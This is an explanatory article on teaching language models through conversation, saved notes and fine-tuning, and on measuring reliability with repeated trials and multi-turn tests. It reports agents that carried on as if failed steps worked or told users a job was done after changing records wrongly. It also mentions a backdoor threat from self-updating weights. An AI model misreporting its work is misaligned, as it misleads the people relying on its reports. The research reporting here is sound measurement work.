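# Can a user train a language model to competence, and how does that differ from one-shot generation?

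## What does it mean for a user to train a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It calculates each prediction using numbers called weights. GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), had 175 billion of them. Weights start out random. During training, a computer compares the model's output with real text, or uses a score for its answers, and adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better.

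In the strict sense, only someone who changes a model's weights trains it. People also use the word more loosely, as when a user corrects a chatbot's drafts and calls that training. The drafts often do improve, but whether the improvement lasts depends on where the corrections are stored.

An editor at an interview podcast might want a model to turn speech-recognition transcripts, full of false starts and misheard words, into something a listener would enjoy reading. The editor has a preference, a fact and a skill to teach the model. The preference is to keep sentences short. The fact is that one guest spells her name Katharyn, even if the transcript spells it differently. The skill is picking the passage that listeners will care about, so that it can run at the top of the page.

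Some of these lessons are easier to put into words than others. The preference fits in one line, although "short" is open to interpretation. The spelling also fits in one line, and the model will get it either right or wrong. Nobody can write down the skill in full. The editor recognizes a good passage on hearing it, and can show the model past choices or reject bad ones, but any rule the editor states, such as "prefer stories to opinions", is likely to fail on some later guest.

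Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, described trying models on his own podcast's transcripts and complained that they do not get better on the job as a human would. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) His June post made whether models can learn on the job a widely debated question. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspected that the problem was easier than it looks.

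### Why a chat leaves the weights alone

Providers stop training a model when they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A provider may well use customer feedback to make new versions, but it does so separately and releases them as updates. Transformer notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not affect its weights.

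Yet a correction does work within a conversation, because it enters the context window, the text a model can read at once when it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Each time the user sends a message, the software passes the whole conversation through the model again. When the editor types "shorter sentences, please", the next passage has shorter sentences because the input now includes that request, while the weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from examples or instructions in the window. A new chat doesn't include the request, so the long sentences return.

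Context windows have grown from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3, about five pages, to a million in Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* estimates that a million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The editor could fit dozens of long interviews into that, with corrections, but they would still be lost when the conversation ended.

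Providers could in principle keep training a model after release. Goedecke argues in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that the mechanics are easy, because a company would feed users' messages into the same pipeline that it used to finish the model. Doing this automatically is hard, because a model that updates itself unattended will probably get worse. Training runs go wrong in ways that people have to notice and repair, and the same model trained on similar data can end up with different abilities by luck. An attacker who can change a model's weights through ordinary use could also plant a hidden behaviour and wait for the model to gain access to somebody's payments.

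Safety testing is another reason to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. Evaluators test one set of weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if the weights keep changing, the evaluators' report soon describes a model that no longer exists. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also lists privacy and the need to undo bad updates as obstacles to learning after deployment.

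Goedecke's prediction that unattended models would decline is based more on experience than on measurement. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has gone some way towards continuous training by training its Composer model on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours (RL is reinforcement learning, training by reward). Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version for signs of decline before releasing it. Frequent updates from live use are therefore possible, at least when staff supervise them. They do little for the podcast editor, because Cursor pools the reactions of many users and one person's taste in sentences would be averaged out.

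### One-shot generation and one-shot prompting

In one-shot generation, unlike teaching over time, the model answers one request, nobody corrects the answer, and nothing carries over to the next request. For example, our editor pastes in a transcript, copies out the result and closes the window. Even if the model reasons at length, writes a draft and revises it before replying, this is still one-shot generation if what it worked out is not kept after the reply.

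One-shot prompting differs from one-shot generation because the "shot" is a worked example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three conditions. The zero-shot prompt contained only a plain-language instruction, the one-shot prompt added a single demonstration of the task, and the few-shot prompt added as many demonstrations as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The weights stayed the same throughout. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the terms in the same way. The editor's one-shot prompt would contain one raw passage, its cleaned-up version, and then the next raw passage for the model to work on.

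The term "zero-shot" was ambiguous from the start. Brown and colleagues note in a footnote that people had used it for any method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, even when the prompt contained demonstrations. People now also use it to refer to the number of tries. When Patel writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "zero shots a working application" from a vague description, he means that it succeeds on the first attempt.

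If the editor supplies one example, takes the answer and never comes back, the exchange is both one-shot prompting and one-shot generation. A month of corrections without a worked example is neither. Allowing only one attempt at each task does not necessarily make an exchange one-shot generation, because the model may carry something over from earlier tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on series of professional assignments. In one setting, models get a single submission per assignment and no explanation of failures, but they keep their notes from one assignment to the next.

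### Three places to keep a lesson

A lesson lasts beyond a single answer only if it is stored in the current conversation, in saved text, or in the model's weights.

A user can teach a model within a conversation without any special setup. The lesson lasts until the chat ends, or until the context window fills up and the software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit the lesson.

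In most products, memory means saved text, which the software keeps outside the model and puts back into the context window in later sessions. In Anthropic's illustration, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. On Thursday, in a new conversation, the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, files and memory) inserts the note before the user's first message.

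To put a lesson into the weights, someone has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They can change the original weights, or keep those fixed and train an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. Afterwards the model behaves differently even without a reminder in the prompt.

Goedecke does not count notes as learning, and Transformer takes much the same view. Both compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Zhao and colleagues do count notes, provided they help with later work. A user doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because the editor wants next month's transcripts to be accurate and will judge either method by that.

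Zhao and colleagues cover all of these cases with one update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is the state saved outside them, and e is the experience available to learn from, such as examples, records of earlier work and feedback. The subscript n counts updates. U is whatever procedure turns the old pair into the new one. It might be a program that summarises chats, or a full training run. (In the original, U has a subscript as well, because the procedure can itself change.)

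Suppose the editor corrects a first transcript. Then e₀ contains the raw text, the model's version and the editor's changes. If the weights are frozen, the update adds a line to the notes and leaves the model unchanged, giving (θ₀, s₁). Fine-tuning on the same corrections produces new weights, θ₁, and may leave the notes empty. A system can also do both. In one-shot generation there is no update, so θ₁ = θ₀ and s₁ = s₀, and the same model processes the second transcript with the same notes.

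The current conversation is part of s. Zhao and colleagues' detailed model of the exam includes the contents of the context window in the harness's state, along with its stored memories. A correction in a chat therefore changes s at once. Closing the chat removes the correction from s unless the user or the software has already copied the lesson into a file.

An update can save the wrong lesson. For example, the editor might cut a rambling answer down to one line because it was dull, and a program that writes notes from such edits might record "keep sentences short". That note repeats a preference already in the file and omits the lesson in judgement that the edit was meant to teach.

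| Where the lesson is | What changes | How long it lasts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The part of s in the context window | Until the chat ends or a summary drops it | The user |
| Saved text | The part of s in files or a database | Until someone edits or deletes it | The user, within what the application's developer allows |
| Weights | θ, including any added weights | Until the provider retires the model | The provider, unless the user runs a model with public weights |

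The user has less control with each step down the table. Anyone can type a correction. With saved text, the application's developer decides what the harness records and when it gives a note back to the model. To train the weights of a commercial model, the user needs the provider's permission. Google lets customers of Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, train adapters for the Gemini models. OpenAI is withdrawing permission to fine-tune its models. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products being phased out, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and from July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

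Those customers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for October 23, 2026. An editor who had taught one of those would have to teach its replacement from scratch, using the old corrections if anyone had kept them. Goedecke counts this among the drawbacks of learning in the weights, since even an adapter may not work with the next model. An editor who kept a page of notes instead could copy it over to the next model.

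## What separates competence at a task from one good answer?

Competence at a task is reliable success on new cases over time, which one good answer can't show. Suppose the podcast editor explains what makes a good opening passage, and the model picks the right one from the next transcript. The model may have learned the lesson, or the interview may have had one obvious highlight that any model would have picked.

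What counts as a new case depends on the lesson. To test whether the model has learned to spell Katharyn, the editor needs a transcript in which the speech-recognition software has garbled her name in a way the editor never corrected. Almost any new transcript will test the preference for short sentences. To test how well the model picks highlights, the editor needs interviews with guests unlike those in the examples. A model that has seen only the editor's choices from interviews with novelists may have learned a rule like "choose the childhood story", which won't help with an interview with a tax economist.

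A competent model also gets the same transcript right when it runs again. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. The model should still succeed weeks later in a new conversation, because in the original chat it may succeed only because the correction is still in the context window. When it cannot tell whether a guest said "fifteen" or "fifty", it should ask the editor or mark the word as doubtful.

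Someone has to decide what counts as good enough, preferably before seeing any results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that people testing agents, which are models that work through a job in steps using tools, set minimum acceptable results before the first run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used the standard it expects of its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met that standard on Epoch's real work tasks.

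### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let p be the chance that a model succeeds on one try, and suppose that the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. It follows that

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success on every one of k tries = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, at least one success is almost certain, because the chance of eight failures in a row is one in a hundred million. The chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a p of about 0.987.

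Which figure matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. One good version is enough for an editor who asks for eight versions of an opening and reads them all. If the same editor publishes eight transcripts without reading them, all eight need to be good.

Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Nobody knows p in advance, so testers run the model n times, count c successes, and estimate both measures from those. The formulas in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) look at every possible group of k runs:

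pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a model succeeds on six of eight runs, there are 28 pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in 15 of those pairs, so pass^2 is about 54%. At least one succeeds in 27 of them, so pass@2 is about 96%.

The estimates hold only if earlier runs don't affect later ones, which may not be true of a model with memory. If the model takes notes during the first run and reads them before the second, the first run serves as practice for the second. To measure how dependable the model was before that practice, the tester has to restore the original notes before each run.

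### Failures that a retry cannot fix

Both of the simple formulas assume that every case is equally hard. If a model instead always solves 90% of cases and never solves the other 10%, its chance of success on a random case is still 0.9. But over eight tries per case, it succeeds every time on 90% of cases, instead of 43%. Retrying doesn't help, because the model succeeds at least once on the same 90%, instead of on nearly all cases.

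Teaching might help this model, because failures that recur on the same cases often have a common cause. Perhaps the bad transcripts all have two guests, and the model keeps attributing one guest's words to the other. One instruction about how to tell the speakers apart could fix all of these errors, though it could also fail if the model is unable to follow who is talking. When failures are random, there may be nothing to teach, and a second run or a check of the output is a better remedy.

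Real tasks fall between these extremes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that made eight attempts at each of 128 programming tasks and succeeded on 19.5% of the attempts. It solved 45 tasks at least once, including 10 on every attempt, and failed every attempt at the other 83. If each attempt had had an independent 19.5% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 105 tasks at least once and none all eight times. Judging by the average success rate alone would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of retrying.

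A user therefore can't learn much from an average score about what to do next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends sorting tasks by whether the agent solves them always, sometimes or never. An editor could do the same by running the model five times on each of a dozen old transcripts, then looking for something to teach in the ones that always go wrong.

### What repeated trials have found

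Current models look much less dependable when they have to be right every time, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Under a stricter score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. When any success in four attempts was enough, they scored 100%.

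The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. If its errors were independent, sixteen answers would all be right only about 70% of the time, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. A user who knows which problems a model tends to get wrong can avoid giving it those problems.

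These scores don't predict how often a model will get ordinary questions wrong. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong, so the exam is built from prompts already known to cause errors. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' single-attempt scores.

Longer jobs give a model more chances to go wrong. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of τ-bench to 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and support for bank and consulting staff. In each, the agent talks to a simulated user, follows several pages of company policy, and changes records in a database. A program then checks the database, so an agent that writes a polite reply but refunds the wrong order fails. Each model tried every task 20 times, and the software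 reset everything between attempts.

| Model | Succeeds on a single try | Succeeds on all 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine percentage points on a single try, and by 30 points when a model must succeed on all 20 tries. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing the every-time score by the single-try score. In Li and colleagues' results, this ratio is 0.71 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.31 for Kimi-K3. Most of Opus 5's successes are therefore on tasks it completes every time, while Kimi-K3's are more often on tasks it sometimes fails.

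Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, but it could do only about a tenth of them dependably. That looks more promising for a teacher than a model that never succeeds, because Qwen can evidently already do most of the tasks. These results don't show whether a user's corrections can make it do them consistently.

Competence at one job may not carry over to a similar one. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts at the retail tasks but only 8% at car insurance, although both involve talking to a customer and updating records under a written policy. Similarly, an editor who finds that a model handles interviews well still knows little about how it will handle panel discussions.

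Models also rarely succeed consistently on programming tasks written by experts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, five times on each task and gave partial credit for incomplete work. Of 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on all five runs, and only 14 earned nothing on all five. Most of the time, a user would have received something useful that still needed fixing.

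In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. They measured reliability separately from accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. A task scores 0.64 if p = 0.9, 0 if p = 0.5, and a perfect 1 if the agent always fails. A model can therefore be entirely consistent and still fail every task, so a user needs to know both its consistency and its accuracy. The study predates the newest models, and the result for Claude Opus 5 suggests that some of them do better.

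### Noticing mistakes and asking questions

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. For example, a model might get ten of the 200 names in a transcript wrong. If it marks 15 names as uncertain and those include all ten errors, an editor can correct the transcript by checking 15 names instead of all 200.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this in two ways. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model needs both, since one that is 90% confident in every name and right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the editor find the errors.

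The business tasks also tested whether agents ask questions. The simulated user starts with an incomplete request and reveals some facts only if asked. On average, 80% of the failures happened because agents did not recover from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition, and sometimes they carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed a record incorrectly, sometimes while telling the user that the job was done, so a user who read only the reply would think the task had succeeded.

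Agents seem to do especially badly when they should do something other than what they set out to do. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of analytical jobs, the right decision may be to go ahead, to stop, or to divert the work. On tasks where the right decision was to divert, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent got 11% of tasks right on all three.

Counting failures also leaves out how bad they are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because 99 harmless runs would hide one disaster. The podcast editor can live with an occasional clumsy sentence, but inventing a quotation from the guest is much worse, so the editor should count those failures separately.

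### How little a clean record proves

After a month without a mistake, the editor may be tempted to stop checking. Suppose the model's true failure rate is f. The chance of n independent successes in a row is then (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for f:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

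The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call f the upper bound at 95% confidence. After 30 clean transcripts, f is about 10%, and a model that fails on 10% of transcripts has only a 43% chance of completing the next eight without a mistake. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean transcripts, or nearly six years of a weekly podcast.

The approximation is inaccurate for very short records, which need the exact formula. Four clean transcripts, a month's worth, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. A single failure in 30 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from roughly 10% to 15%.

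Even these bounds are optimistic if the cases resemble one another. Running one transcript 30 times tests only one case, and an editor who tests 30 different interviews with native English speakers learns little about how the model would handle a guest with a heavy accent. The small coding agent worked on the same 128 tasks in two sessions, succeeding on 103 of 512 attempts in the first and 97 of 512 in the second. The totals are close because the tasks were identical, and a new batch of tasks could have produced a very different score.

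### Showing that the teaching caused the improvement

If a model does better after a month of corrections, the reason may be that the later transcripts were easier or that the provider released a better model in the meantime, rather than the corrections themselves. The editor needs a few controls to rule out these other explanations.

The first step is to set aside some transcripts, called held-out tasks, before teaching begins and never use them for examples or corrections. Without them, a model can score well by repeating corrections it has already seen. Companies that publish tests have the same worry, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private.

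Next, the editor should run the same model on the held-out transcripts with and without the lessons, around the same date. The runs without lessons should use an empty notes file if the lessons were saved as notes, or the original weights if the model was fine-tuned. If the editor judges the drafts by taste, as with choosing highlights, someone should hide from the editor which version produced each draft.

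*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text games with hidden and often perverse rules, such as one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Claude Opus 5 played each game five or ten times. When it could read the complete record of its earlier games, its normalised score rose by 11.4 points between the first few games and the last few. When the software discarded the record after each game, the score fell by 5.1 points. Access to the records therefore made a difference of about 16.5 points, more than the 11.4-point rise alone suggests. In half of the games, the researchers also changed the characters, objects or layout between rounds while keeping the rules, so that a model could not succeed by replaying its old moves.

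Chance alone can make a model seem to have learned or forgotten a task. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites and other software, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two identical runs. Yet 17.3% of the tasks changed result, with about 24 going from pass to fail and as many from fail to pass. At that rate, an editor who tries ten transcripts once before a lesson and once after should expect one or two results to change even if the lesson had no effect.

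Running each transcript several times reduces this noise, and McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* applies to agents, helps to judge whether the remaining difference is due to chance. The test counts only tasks that changed between "always solved" and "not always solved". Suppose 12 transcripts became always solved after the teaching and 3 stopped being so. If the teaching had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. For a split of 9 to 6 the figure is about 61%, so the editor would have no good reason to credit the teaching.

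The editor should also write down the conditions of each test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists what to record, including the model version, prompts, tools, memory contents, and the points at which a person steps in. If two of these change at once, the editor can't tell from the scores which one made the difference.

A later retest shows whether the improvement lasted. It should use the system as it is at the time of the retest, because by June a lesson from March may be in a notes file with dozens of others, some of which contradict it. The editor also needs a second set of transcripts, from jobs the model handled well before the teaching started, to check that it still handles them well. A model that has learned to cut rambling answers may also start cutting jokes. Gains and losses can cancel out in the overall score, so the editor has to compare the old and new results transcript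 by transcript.

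## How does a model learn within one conversation, and where does that stop?

When the editor types "her name is spelled Katharyn", the model can use the correction in the next passage because of attention, a calculation that lets each position in the text take in information from earlier positions.

### How a correction reaches the next answer

The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In every layer of the network, the weights convert the vector at each position into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value flows into the current one:

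output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

q is the current query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at position i, and d is the number of entries in q. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The fraction turns the matches into shares that sum to 1.

Suppose the model is about to write the guest's name and only two earlier positions matter. After the division by √d, the misspelling "Catherine" in the transcript has a match of 1 and the editor's correction has a match of 3. Since exp(1) is about 2.7 and exp(3) about 20.1, the correction gets 88% of the attention. If the misspelling occurs 40 times, however, the correction's share falls to 16%. Real models run many of these calculations side by side, in dozens of layers, and can learn during training to favour instructions, but a correction is still only one part of the text that shapes the next word.

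### Why examples work as lessons

Attention explains how information moves through the model, but not why a model trained to predict text should pick up a task from a few examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents hang together. A page of recipes usually continues with recipes, so a model that predicts text well has to work out what sort of document it is reading. Given a prompt full of examples, it does the same thing and infers the task they have in common, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. It then answers as that task requires:

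p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Suppose an editor gives a model passages before and after editing, and the task could be either removing filler words or condensing heavily. The model initially assigns a probability of 80% to removing filler and 20% to condensing. If each example is six times as likely under condensing as under removing filler, the probability of condensing rises to 60% after one example, 90% after two and 98% after three. A fourth adds little. An example that fits both tasks equally well doesn't change the probabilities, however good the editing is.

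Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained on artificial text. The networks learned from examples and reproduced some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples and answers that sometimes got worse when examples were given. The theory fits large models less exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which requires that a learner's predictions, on average, don't drift as it adds examples drawn from those predictions. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the examples carries no information.

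In a rival account, attention performs something like a small training run on the examples. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) presents this account for transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Take a prompt that pairs x = 1 with y = 2, pairs x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. Ordinary training would fit a rule y = wx by reducing the error

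L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

Starting from w = 0, the slope of the error is −2 − 8 = −10. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1 and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. A second step gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, and a third gives a prediction of 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6.

Attention can produce the first of those predictions without storing w anywhere. Let the query be 3, the keys 1 and 2, and the values 2 and 4. Multiply each value by the match between its key and the query, add the results, and scale by the step size:

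0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

Additional layers can take further steps. The match is exact only for a simplified form of attention without the exponentials. The sum also includes any errors in the prompt. If the second example had wrongly given y as 1, the prediction would have been 0.1 × (6 + 6) = 1.2.

Most of the evidence for this account comes from transformers trained on random regression problems, as in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). Even in this setting, researchers disagree about which method the transformers learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its gradient. In the example above, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5, and dividing 10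 by 5 gives w = 2 in one step.

None of these experiments shows that a commercial model literally does either calculation when it tidies up an interview. The Bayesian account is more useful to a teacher because it suggests choosing examples that rule out the wrong reading of the task.

Examples in a prompt may teach a model something new, or they may only select among things it already knows how to do. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning mostly recombines what the model has already learned. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with altered rules that they had to infer from examples. With no examples, models scored about 20%, because the ordinary answer is still right that often. GPT-5 improved steadily as the number of examples increased, while a model with 1.5 billion weights went from 17.4% to 19.4% with eight examples and stayed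 there with 64. A strong model can therefore learn a rule it has never seen, although it may be building that rule from familiar operations.

### What more examples buy

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) added examples one at a time, in many random orders, and found that much of the average improvement came within the first eight. Performance did not level off at a consistent point across orderings, and a model could do worse with one example than with none. An editor who tries one example and sees no benefit may have picked a bad example.

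Longer context windows let researchers try hundreds of examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 100 to 200 helped about as much as going from 10 to 20. GPT-4o improved less steadily. On the altered arithmetic, GPT-5 levelled off at around 32 examples.

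Adding too many examples to a prompt can lower a model's accuracy. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 76% to 73% on a set of science questions when the number of examples doubled from 256 to 512. The best number varied widely between models and tasks. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply past 900 examples in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning kept improving with more data. These declines occurred in models much weaker than today's best, which may handle more examples.

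The choice of examples can matter more than the number. *From Few to Many* (2025) ranked examples by how much they helped and found that a few of the best could match or beat the whole collection. For the podcast, the editor could sensibly start with a dozen edited passages from very different guests, then add more as long as scores on held-out transcripts keep rising.

### The same information at once or in pieces

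Users often don't give a model all the information at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance. They took 600 complete requests, covering Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries, and split each into pieces. In one of the mathematics problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages say how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and, finally, how fast they melt.

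A model that answers before the last message will say three hours. The correct answer is five because eight snowballs melt every hour, so the model has to give up its earlier answer.

Each of 15 models received every request in three forms: the original, the pieces as a list in a single message, and the pieces one message at a time, with GPT-4o mini playing the user. Ten runs of each produced more than 200,000 conversations. Models scored 95% as high on the list as on the original, so the rewording itself lowered scores only slightly. Spreading the pieces over several messages cut scores by an average of 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.4% to 68.1% on Python functions and from 97.8% to 36.3% on software commands.

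Most of the decline was in reliability. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs on a request (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Scores on the good runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So in a long conversation, a model can often still produce a good answer but is much less likely to do so every time.

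Simple fixes did little. A gap of around 30 points remained even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero. In a later version of the study, Laban and colleagues (2026) warned the models that requests might be incomplete and gained about one percentage point. They also note that the scoring favoured the longer conversations, because a model could make several attempts and got credit for the best one.

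Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a document about as well when given two sentences at a time as when given it all at once, because new sentences hardly affect the translation of earlier ones. The podcast editor can likewise send passages for tidying one by one without much risk. Choosing the best passage of an interview this way is riskier, since each new passage might change the answer.

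The simulated users in these tests supplied missing requirements but never objected to a wrong guess, so the experiment measures the harm from an incomplete brief better than the benefit of correction. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models take a user's silence as approval and build on their mistaken assumptions. An editor who says "no, that's wrong" gives the model more information. But Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, because real users also change their minds and leave things out.

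### Newer models lose less, but still lose

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the six tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost 13.7 points, and Grok 4.5, which lost 16.4. The older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok had the highest score on complete requests but not the smallest loss, so a model's rank on single requests doesn't show how much its score will drop in conversation.

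Liu and colleagues found a far larger drop for GPT-5.2, from about 91% to 48.5%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues left out captions and summaries, and Li and colleagues saw the least decline on summaries. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), Luna lost 5.4 points on average even when it could search documents for the facts it needed.

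Scores decline similarly in other tests, but the cause is unclear. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 for its first answer and 59.0 for its second, but follow-up questions may be harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), scores were 2 to 16 points higher on opening requests than on second follow-ups, perhaps partly because the grading model did not have access to some of the earlier evidence.

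Failures at individual steps add up when every step has to be right. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can build a user interface and then revise it over five steps in total. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 74.9% of individual steps but passed all five in only 37.3% of cases.

### When the model's own replies get in the way

A wrong draft stays in the context window after the user has rejected it. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the last message again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most with software commands and hurt performance on programming, where earlier code is often worth keeping. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since only 43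 of 60 selected edits had the same kind of effect across three runs.

They also blanked out one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, at least one of these edits improved the result. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether removing it would help, so a user can't fix a conversation just by deleting the latest exchange.

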